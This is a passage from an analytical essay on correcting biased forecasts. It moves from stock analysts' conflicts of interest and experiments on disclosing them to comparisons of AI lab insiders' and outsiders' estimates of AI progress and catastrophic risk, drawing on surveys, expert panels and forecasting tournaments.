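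Small investors may not have known who was affiliated, since finding out takes time. But they could see that very few recommendations (fewer than 5%) were "sell" or "strong sell". They could also have favored brokers that never underwrite anything, whose recommendations were the least inflated, though Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that they didn't.

Another possible explanation for the large investors' caution is that they had heard the same good news and bought before the recommendation came out. The number of large trades was already 21% above its usual level on the day before a recommendation, compared with 11% for small trades. Early buying could explain why large investors hardly reacted to a "buy", but not why they sold after a "hold".

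Small investors did become more skeptical during a scandal. In April 2002 Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, published emails in which Merrill Lynch analysts, including Henry Blodget, disparaged shares that the firm was recommending. From May to December, small investors no longer bought after a "buy" or "strong buy" recommendation, except for a "buy" from brokers that never underwrote shares or bonds. They ignored a "strong buy" even from those brokers. But the scandal may not explain any of this change, because brokers also simplified their rating scales in 2002 and re-rated many companies at once, so many of that year's recommendations contained no news.

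### Telling people about the conflict

If small investors don't know about a conflict of interest, the obvious remedy is to tell them. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested disclosure in an experiment. Some participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar, which they saw only briefly and from a distance, and they earned more for accurate guesses. Others examined the jar closely and sent the guessers advice. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. In one version, the guessers learned that their adviser profited from high guesses.

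Advisers who earned more when guesses were accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers with a reason to push the guess up suggested about $20 if that reason was hidden and about $24 if it was disclosed. Guessers who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They guessed less accurately than those who weren't told, and their advisers earned more.

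Cain, Loewenstein and Moore offer two reasons why advisers might exaggerate. An adviser who expects the listener to discount an estimate will inflate it first, as a seller raises a price before haggling. Advisers may also feel that exaggerating is fair once the listener has been warned.

Later experiments have not always produced the same result. In Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters's 2013 paper, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*, advisers were equally untruthful whether or not the people they advised knew about the conflict of interest, and those people trusted them just as much either way. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014 that disclosure made advice more biased when advisers could not avoid their conflict. When advisers could avoid it, the prospect of disclosure led many to do so, and their advice improved.

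The last result seems the most relevant to policy. A brokerage can decide whether to do investment banking, but its junior analyst can't, so a disclosure rule might improve the firm's choices but worsen the analyst's reports. Unlike the advisers in these experiments, analysts deal with the same large clients for years. A client who catches an analyst exaggerating can stop listening to her or vote against her in the annual rankings.

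The experiments also suggest that forecasters can offset any correction they know about. If Ben learns that his readers subtract 5 cents, he can add 5 cents to his forecasts. The fitted line would eventually adjust, but his new forecasts would mislead people until then.

### Two reforms and a fall in optimism

Regulators tried to remove the reasons for bias. Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), which took effect in October 2000, requires American companies to release important information to everyone at once. Managers could no longer reward friendly analysts with private hints, so analysts had less reason to please them. The 2003 settlement ended payments to analysts for investment banking work, separated the banks' research and investment banking departments, and kept analysts out of meetings where bankers compete for clients. Industry rules from 2002 imposed some similar limits on all brokers.

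Armen Hovakimian and Ekkachai Saenyasiri studied forecasts of annual earnings from 1984 to 2006 to see whether regulation had reduced analysts' optimism. According to LeCompte's *Regulations Suppressing Analysts’ Earnings Optimism?*, a summary of their 2008 draft, the average forecast before Regulation FD was too high by about 2% of the share price, or $1 on a $50 share. After Regulation FD the bias was smaller but still present, even when they allowed for the state of the economy. After the settlement, the average bias fell to 0.6%, or 30 cents on the same share. The median bias disappeared, and the typical forecast no longer started high and then fell as the results approached.

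The fall was about the same at the 12 firms that eventually signed the settlement as at firms that had not. If the settlement's terms had caused the fall, it should have been larger at the firms that signed. Perhaps the others changed because the 2002 rules applied to them too, or because they feared being next. In the published version of their paper, Hovakimian and Saenyasiri accept that nobody can separate the settlement's effect from that of the related rules.

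Technology shares had also crashed, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had made executives personally answerable for their companies' accounts. Fewer companies were reporting the enormous losses that account for most of analysts' measured optimism, so the average error would have shrunk even if analysts had forecast exactly as before. The fall in the median error is better evidence that analysts changed, because such losses barely affect it.

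Some analysts had also begun to issue more negative recommendations before the settlement. In the data that Malmendier and Shanthikumar used, analysts whose banks had underwritten a company's shares issued only 154 "sell" or "strong sell" recommendations between late 1993 and the end of 2002. Of these, 69 came in 2002, and Morgan Stanley, then under investigation, issued 22 of them. Investigations and bad publicity may have caused part of the change credited to the settlement.

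Recommendations improved less than forecasts did. Ohad Kadan, Leonardo Madureira, Rong Wang and Tzachi Zach reported in 2009 that after the reforms, affiliated analysts were no more likely than others to publish favorable recommendations, but were still reluctant to publish unfavorable ones. Optimism about earnings also returned in the financial crisis, several years after the settlement. In the data that van Binsbergen and colleagues used, the gap between analysts' forecasts and the random forest's widened sharply during the crisis. This looks more like a failure to see the crisis coming than a return of the old incentives.

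The reforms also made older corrections inaccurate. Subtracting 2% of the share price from each forecast would have been right on average in the 1990s. By 2005, the same subtraction would have turned forecasts that were 30 cents too high on a $50 share into forecasts 70 cents too low.

### What a correction needs

A fitted line needs enough past forecasts with known outcomes, from people who still forecast in the same way. The step-down rule for recommendations doesn't need a track record for each analyst, but the reader does have to know which way analysts are biased. Suppose a reader takes 5% off every earnings forecast because analysts are optimistic, and does this to a forecast of $2.08 made just before a company reports $2.10. The forecast was already 2 cents too low, perhaps so that the company could beat it, and the correction lowers it to $1.98, which is 12 cents too low.

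Without a track record or a known direction of bias, a reader can still compare the forecast with a neutral benchmark, made by a person or a formula with nothing to gain. Combining the two can work better than replacing the biased forecast with the benchmark. Eric So compared analysts' earnings forecasts with a formula's forecasts for the same companies, and calculated the mix that would have predicted earnings best. It was −0.291 + 0.857 × the analysts' forecast + 0.242 × the formula's forecast. If the analysts forecast $2.40 and the formula gives $1.50, the mix gives $2.13, which is much closer to the analysts' forecast.

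## Compare AI insiders' estimates with outsiders'

An investor can compare an analyst's earnings forecast with the result of a formula, which isn't biased by a stake in the company. Nobody has a formula for human extinction, so an insider's risk estimate can only be compared with other people's estimates. This comparison measures the insider's relative optimism, and it can be made without knowing the outcome. A lab employee is relatively optimistic if they give a lower probability of catastrophe than outsiders do, and relatively pessimistic if they give a higher one.

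Surveys have found little difference between the forecasts of people in the AI industry and those of other AI experts. Lab heads and AI safety specialists differ much more from other experts. But most comparisons between industry and other experts concern how fast AI will progress, not how likely it is to kill people.

### Toxicologists and shuttle engineers

Toxicologists who work in industry tend to see chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government do. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, describes a survey of 170 members of the Society of Toxicology, published in full in 1992, that found this difference. The industry toxicologists were also somewhat more confident that animal tests in general predict effects on human health. But when a test suggested that a chemical causes cancer, they were less confident than the others that the result applied to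 people.

A cheerful temperament doesn't easily explain that switch, since someone who simply trusts animal tests should also trust them when the results are bad. The industry toxicologists may have had a scientific reason, because cancer tests often give animals far larger doses than people encounter, but academic toxicologists know that too.

The pattern also appeared in Canada, where *Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) found that toxicologists' technical judgments varied with their affiliation, gender and worldview. In Britain, *Evaluating Chemical Risks* reports that toxicologists in industry had more favorable attitudes to chemicals than those in universities. Neil and colleagues call this kind of bias "a natural outgrowth of the scientific ambiguity". Toxicologists disagreed sharply about whether animal tests work at all, which left plenty of room for an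 employer's influence, and the science of AI risk is even less settled.

The public's answers show why a comparison group needs to know the subject. Portland residents worried about chemicals much more than toxicologists did, and fewer than half of the residents understood that exposure to a carcinogen doesn't make a person likely to get cancer. A reader who compared industry toxicologists only with the public would have found a large gap and might have attributed all of it to the toxicologists' employers.

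The gap between engineers and managers at NASA was much larger. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew in January 1986. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew as high as about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

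NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles. If the risk was 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing at least two was about 39%. If the risk was 1 in 100,000, the chance was about one in a million.

Feynman thought the managers might have wanted to reassure the government so it would keep paying, or they might have believed their own figure, which would mean they and their engineers hardly talked to each other. He couldn't tell which, just as an outsider can't tell Carla from Dev. But he had a benchmark from outside the shuttle program. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25, and he thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100.

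AI has no record comparable to the shuttle's past flights, but the shuttle is still a useful precedent because its engineers and managers were both insiders. The engineers' jobs depended on the shuttle as much as the managers' did, and averaging their estimates into a single "NASA view" would have lost the better one.

### A panel of 339 experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now asks insiders and outsiders questions about AI every month, each tied to a specific date. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, known as LEAP, and its first three surveys, which began in June 2025. The panel has 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at the labs. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their answers in writing.

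Members of the public and a group of superforecasters also answered. Most of the superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a US government forecasting tournament, and the others did very well in a public tournament.

The panel's questions mostly concern what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. Experts expected more than the public did on most of them:

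| Question | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 75% | 50% |
| Share of US work hours that generative AI assists by 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| Chance that AI matters at least as much as a "technology of the millennium", such as the printing press | 32% | 22% |

Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts and expected slightly less progress.

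Experts' employers made little difference to their estimates. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy, and found small gaps that were rarely distinguishable from chance. This is surprising because most financial pressures on capability forecasts favor early dates. If those pressures strongly affected the whole industry, its members' forecasts should have differed noticeably from those of economists, few of whom gain when a lab's valuation rises.

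The finding is weaker evidence than it looks. Most people in the AI industry don't work at one of the few labs that train the most capable systems, so results for "industry" as a whole may not reflect what lab employees think. Academic computer scientists also have a stake in AI, through grants, consulting and former students who might hire them. They are like stock analysts whose bank doesn't work for a company but hopes to manage its next share sale. Comparing industry with academics may therefore miss a bias that both groups share.

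The panel is also too small to detect a modest gap. Suppose 20 of its members work at the labs, and experts' forecasts of a test score have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The average forecast of those 20 would have to differ from everyone else's by about 11 points to be distinguishable from chance. Agrawal and Chen could rule out a large effect because their sample was much bigger.

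### Why lab leaders expect faster progress

The panel differed sharply from the people who run the labs. Murphy and colleagues note that lab leaders were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The panel considered three scenarios for 2030. The average expert gave a 23% chance to the one closest to the leaders' claims and 28% to one in which progress levels off near its 2025 level.

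Experts predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of the world, so the percentages aren't quite probabilities. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. An expert who was almost certain of moderate progress might still expect a fifth of the panel to disagree. The institute later changed its report to clarify what the percentages mean.

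Selection probably explains some of the gap, since people who believe powerful AI is close are more likely to found or lead AI labs. Leaders also have to raise billions of dollars from investors, which gives them a stronger reason than most of their staff to promise early results. They usually give their forecasts in speeches and interviews, while the panel answered a questionnaire, so the two groups were also addressing different audiences.

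Lab leaders may know more, but there is reason to think salesmanship or selection partly explains their early dates. If what they had seen inside the labs were the main reason, their technical staff should have expected those dates too, and the panel's industry members should have leaned at least slightly that way, but neither group did.

The experts have since moved toward the leaders' view, however. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that both experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months before spring 2026. That is some evidence that the gap between leaders and experts in 2025 wasn't due only to hype from the leaders.

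### Forecasts of catastrophe in mid-2026

Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. The public was much less alarmed than the experts, whereas in toxicology it was more alarmed.

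Another question concerned a far worse event, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute asked for separate answers for a world where AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant (slow progress) and one where it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks (rapid progress). The median expert answered:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
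|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A straight line between the panel's figures for 2030 and 2050 gives a rough median estimate of about 2% for September 2036, assuming rapid progress. Hubinger's estimate for the same date was more than 10%, at least five times as high, even though he was estimating the chance that everyone dies and the panel was estimating the chance that a tenth of humanity does. So if working at a lab affected his estimate, it probably pushed it up, the opposite of what happened to the industry toxicologists.

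The table also shows how a disagreement about speed can look like a disagreement about danger. A lab engineer and a professor could both accept the panel's figures for 2100, 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, and ignore anything in between. If the engineer gives rapid progress an 80% chance and the professor gives it 20%, the engineer's risk estimate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%, and the professor's is 3.6%. The engineer's estimate is more than twice as high, even though they agree about how dangerous AI would be at either speed.

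An engineer and a professor who expect AI to reach the same FrontierMath score in 2030 might still differ tenfold on the probability that a system with that score would kill anyone. The small gaps between industry and other experts in 2025 were on questions about progress and adoption, so we can't tell from them whether the two groups agree about catastrophe. The institute's summary of the 2026 forecasts gives only a combined median for industry and other experts.

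The experts' written reasons suggest that inside knowledge would settle only part of the dispute. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because governments and society get less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster could reach the 10% threshold, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. Lab employees can judge better than most people how fast models are improving, but they have no special insight into how governments will respond to an accident.

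### Authors at AI conferences

Grace and colleagues put the risk question to far more people. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the organizers wrote in 2023 to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues, about 20,000 people. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median on similar questions was also at least 5% in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The organizers ran another survey in 2024, but AI Impacts had not published the results when it wrote the FAQ.

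Respondents from industry and from academia both had medians of at least 5%, so industry respondents as a group don't consider the danger negligible. The two groups could still differ substantially. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so many choose exactly 5%. If 30% of one group and 45% of the other answered above 5%, both could have a median of exactly 5%. The median also moved between 5% and 10% depending on how the question was worded, which could make a small difference between the groups hard to detect.

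Only 15% of those invited replied, and a survey can mislead badly if worried people are more likely to take it. If 20% of researchers who put the risk at 5% or more replied, against 10% of the rest, then 50 replies from each group would represent 250 worried researchers and 500 others. Half of the respondents would be worried, compared with a third of the field.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to think the actual bias is smaller than that:

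- The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk.
- About 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have walked out when they saw the word "extinction".
- In 2022 the organizers sent invitations with different combinations of logos, some of them from groups known for worrying about AI, and found no consistent effect on the response rate. They admit that this was not a careful experiment.
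- People who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

AI Impacts has a stake in defending its own survey, but the last of these checks is persuasive, because people who barely remember thinking about a subject are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey because of it. The same check also weakens the case for treating the 5% as expert judgment. If people who have hardly considered the question and people who have studied it give similar answers, those answers may reflect a habit of writing 5% for anything unlikely but possible more than they reflect knowledge of AI.

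Other differences in who replied probably had small effects. Women replied only about two-thirds as often as average and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they made up about a tenth of the researchers. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often and gave higher risk estimates, so their lower response rate would have pulled the result down. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea, an objection that a higher response rate would not address.

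### Attitudes and policies

University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, mainly about their attitudes. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 25% of those in the AI industry thought companies should be allowed to train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics agreed with the public, and were even more likely to say that companies should need creators' explicit permission.

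Free training data is worth a lot to AI companies, so a gap of 5 percentage points is surprisingly small. But the question is about what companies should be allowed to do, so no later event can show that either group was wrong. The gap may reflect different interests or values, but it isn't a forecasting bias.

The same survey's finding on extinction is compatible with the conference survey's, though the two seem to conflict. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the university team's own article on the results, writes that most are not. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still spend her career worrying about misinformation, because misinformation is already a problem and she can do something about it.

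The response rate is a bigger concern. AI Impacts, a rival in this field, puts it at 4% for the University College London survey. It adds that the organizers didn't fully explain how they chose which researchers to invite, and that they excluded about 20% of the completed responses. With so few replies, a fairly small difference in who chose to respond could change the results a lot.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That is striking from people whose careers depend on AI, but we can't infer from it how likely they think a catastrophe is. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% may want to stop because 1% of eight billion people is 80 million, while one who puts it at 20% may want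 to continue because they think a less careful country would build such systems first. Coxon described the second attitude among his colleagues at Anthropic.

### From 0.38% to 25%

The people who work on AI's dangers are the most worried about it. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, an event for leading figures in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among conference authors.

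| Who answered | When | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 3% |
| Authors at AI conferences | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | within 100 years | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2% |
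| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | 10% |
| Summit attendees | 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |

The estimates cover different events, which explains part of the spread. One summit attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Different events can't explain why the AI experts' median in 2022 was eight times the superforecasters', because both groups answered the same question.

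Selection almost certainly explains much of the summit's 25% estimate. People who think the danger is negligible rarely devote their careers to it or get invited to an event about it. One critic complained that the organizers invited people partly for their views, gave them essays by prominent members of the same circle, and then polled them. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read the essays. If so, the essays didn't influence those answers, but the choice of guests still affected the result.

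How pessimistic an insider seems depends on which of these medians you compare them with. Hubinger is very pessimistic compared with conference authors. He would look fairly ordinary among the summit's attendees, though his deadline is much earlier than theirs. The choice of peer group mattered just as much for stock analysts' growth forecasts. The closest match for Hubinger is a safety researcher who doesn't work at a lab.

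A 2021 survey came close to comparing insiders' estimates with outsiders'. It went to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied, some from OpenAI and others from universities and nonprofits. Nobody named DeepMind as an employer. The median estimates were a 20% chance that humanity would lose most of its potential because of too little technical safety research, and a 30% chance that it would do so because AI systems did not pursue what the people deploying them intended. With 44 people spread over half a dozen employers, one or two unusual answers could create or hide a difference between OpenAI and the rest.

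### What lab researchers may know

Interviews can show in more detail how people inside the labs think, but not how common their views are. In a recent set of interviews, 20 of 25 AI researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They largely agreed that AI agents would get better at coding and mathematics and eventually at developing AI itself. But researchers at universities were more skeptical than those at the leading labs that AI would then begin to improve itself at an explosive rate.

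The panel's broad "industry" category could easily miss this difference, which affects risk estimates directly because Coxon said he feared rapid self-improvement. Lab researchers may take rapid self-improvement more seriously because they see unreleased models and watch them do a growing part of the work. They may also have joined a lab because they already expected it, or have come to expect it after years among colleagues who do. One round of interviews can't separate these explanations, because everyone answered after choosing an employer.

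Experts also vary in how well they know the arguments about risk, wherever they work. In another survey, 78% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as their own survival. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

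Understanding the argument behind an estimate like Hubinger's may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about it. Both could be true. Either way, the least worried experts are a doubtful benchmark for his estimate, because some of them have never encountered the argument. Safety researchers outside the labs have encountered it, but this selection effect also influences them most.

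## Test AI insiders when the feared outcome cannot be scored

Comparing insiders with outsiders shows who is more worried, but not who is right, and waiting for the outcome would give the answer too late to use. We can partly test insiders by checking their shorter-term forecasts and by looking at what some of them do for their beliefs, such as leaving their jobs, signing statements or giving something up.

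Lab leaders have predicted the pace of AI progress better than most other forecasters. They have often expected AI to improve somewhat sooner than it did, while most others have expected much slower progress than occurred. But people who forecast AI progress about equally well disagree enormously about how dangerous AI is, so a good record on progress is weak evidence that someone's risk estimate is accurate.

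### What lab leaders predicted

Every year Jessica Taylor collects predictions about AI and grades those that have come due. Most of the predictions below are from Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*. The one by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a report on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

| Who | What they expected | By when | What happened |
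|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI is probably smarter than any single human | end of 2025 | not by then |
| Musk, 2025 | AI is smarter than any human at anything | end of 2026 | not by early December 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | not by then, in Taylor's judgment |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | his team and outside mathematicians solve a famous open problem | July 2026 | OpenAI solved it in September 2026 |
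| Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic, 2025 | AI works alone for eight hours | mid-2026 | depends on how often it must succeed |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI can make "very small discoveries" | 2026 | AI solved two of the most famous problems in mathematics |

Musk's forecasts are the most clearly biased. When the year he had predicted ended, he postponed his date by a year, which readers can notice without a benchmark.

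Amodei's error is harder to measure. Taylor graded Amodei's forecast as false "in the relevant sense" because the number of lines of code is a poor measure of who is doing the programming. A grader who counted lines might have judged it less harshly. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs, so Amodei seems to have been early rather than wrong.

Schrittwieser's forecast didn't specify a success rate. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the longest software task a model can finish, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes at an 80% success rate. Models can usually handle tasks several times longer at a 50% success rate, so the forecast was wrong at 80% but probably right at 50%.

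OpenAI erred in the opposite direction. It was confident of "more significant discoveries" only from 2028, but its own systems made some in 2026. A company that hyped its technology at every opportunity would have predicted them sooner.

This table can't show the average lab leader's error. Taylor points out that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect the most from AI. A leader who privately expected little progress in 2025 had no reason to announce it, so wouldn't appear in the table.

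### Millennium Prize problems

Hassabis had in mind one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In August and September 2025, when people had solved only one of the seven, LEAP's panelists estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help to solve it. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The 57 panelists from industry gave much the same answers as the economists, computer scientists and policy researchers, and so did the superforecasters and the public.

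On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had shown that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. The proof had already passed a check in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several checking programs.

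Both results surprised the forecasters. Even after Navier-Stokes was solved, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another of the problems would be solved by the end of the year. If both 10% estimates had been sound and the two events independent, both would have happened about one time in a hundred. But the same rapid improvement in AI produced both results, so the forecasters made something closer to one large mistake than two separate ones.

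The panel's answers varied enough to allow a rough score. A quarter of the experts had put the probability by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter had put it at 10% or less. A reader who trusted both groups equally in 2025 should now trust the first at least five times as much as the second on questions like this.

Panelists disagreed about how much weight to give Hassabis's forecast. In their written reasons, those with high estimates often cited it as strong evidence, while those with low estimates mostly ignored it or dismissed what companies say about themselves. One panelist cited the president of the Clay institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. The president had no AI product to sell, but AI solved one of the problems 15 months later. Hassabis's forecast, made with a large stake in being believed, was about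 two months early and named the wrong company.

Still, some of the low estimates may have had nothing to do with AI, because panelists may have been forecasting when the prize would be awarded rather than when a problem would be solved. Clay's rules require at least two years between a solution's publication and the award, and many panelists thought this made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that nobody had collected the prize money by December 3, and that OpenAI won't seek it.

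The question also required a contribution that people probably couldn't have made without AI. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still working through it. If the proof is correct, a strict grader could refuse to count the AI result on the Riemann hypothesis, but this would not affect the Navier-Stokes result.

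Unlike stock analysts, lab leaders can also pay to make a forecast come true, so when they predict that AI will solve a problem, they are partly describing a plan. OpenAI's agents worked on Navier-Stokes for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million in computing and electricity. This advantage helps with predictions about mathematics, where money buys more attempts and a computer can check the answer, but much less with predicting whether governments will keep a dangerous system under control.

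### Worried forecasters and cautious ones

If insiders are frightened because they overrate the technology, frightened people should forecast too much progress. We can test this with a survey of forecasts for 2025, for which the website AI Digest recruited 421 forecasters, mainly through X and its newsletter. Epoch AI, an AI research group, reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half of the forecasters expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Few groups outside the labs are closer to Hubinger in outlook.

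| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting point | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
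| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The worried forecasters underestimated AI's results on four of the five tests of ability, though only slightly on two of them, and predicted about half the revenue that the companies earned. So their worry, at least in 2025, didn't come from expecting too much of AI. The only thing they badly overestimated was how many other people would come to share their concern.

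After a year of results, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 had done about as well as those who expected them later. The results therefore gave no reason to prefer either group, though the two groups disagreed about when the world would change radically.

Epoch AI's reading of the forecasters' reasons also shows that arguments from motives can be badly wrong. Many respondents expected labs to be reluctant to report high scores on Cybench, because an AI system that is good at hacking invites scrutiny. They lowered their forecasts accordingly, but the labs reported the scores.

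Superforecasters have less to gain from AI than most people in the field, and their forecasts of its progress have been worse. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the first 38 questions from its 2022 tournament. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what then happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
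|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios together would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results came from the same improvement in language models, and if they count as one piece of evidence, the advantage is only about 3 to 1. The right figure is probably closer to the second.

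The superforecasters also had earlier evidence that their forecasts of AI progress were too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt in which both AI experts and superforecasters greatly underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark. By the second year the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

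In the same tournament, experts were less accurate than superforecasters on some climate questions. Climate experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. On removing carbon dioxide directly from the air, the experts' forecast was 60 times too high and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. Perhaps experts in any technology expect it to advance quickly, whether from enthusiasm or because enthusiasts choose the field. That tendency would make their forecasts too optimistic when progress is slow, but it would look like insight when progress is fast. Over all the questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate.

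Both groups' forecasts still lagged AI progress in 2026. In a LEAP survey that opened on April 20, the median expert expected the longest task that AI could finish 80% of the time to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster said 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure for Mythos that already reached more than four fifths of the increase experts expected by the end of the year.

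### Accurate forecasters disagree about danger

In the 2022 tournament, people who forecast well in the short run didn't lean towards one view of the danger, so these records don't help with risk estimates. The institute sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero.

One possible reason is that the short-run questions, such as the price of hydrogen, had little to do with the long-run ones, such as the risk of extinction. A later study by the institute connected the two much more closely. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about an experiment by the nonprofit Active Site. The experiment tested whether AI helps beginners do the kind of laboratory work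 needed to reconstruct a virus, which is one of the main ways people fear AI could cause a mass-casualty disaster.

Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks in a laboratory and minimal instructions. It randomly assigned some to use only the internet and others to use AI models as well. It then counted how many completed three core tasks.

| Who forecast | Success with the internet only | Success with AI as well |
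|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Nearly everybody overestimated AI here, whereas on benchmarks they had underestimated it. The superforecasters came closest, but with so few people in each group, their lead could be chance. If it is real, their caution hurt their forecasts of test scores but helped them predict whether those scores translate into practical skill.

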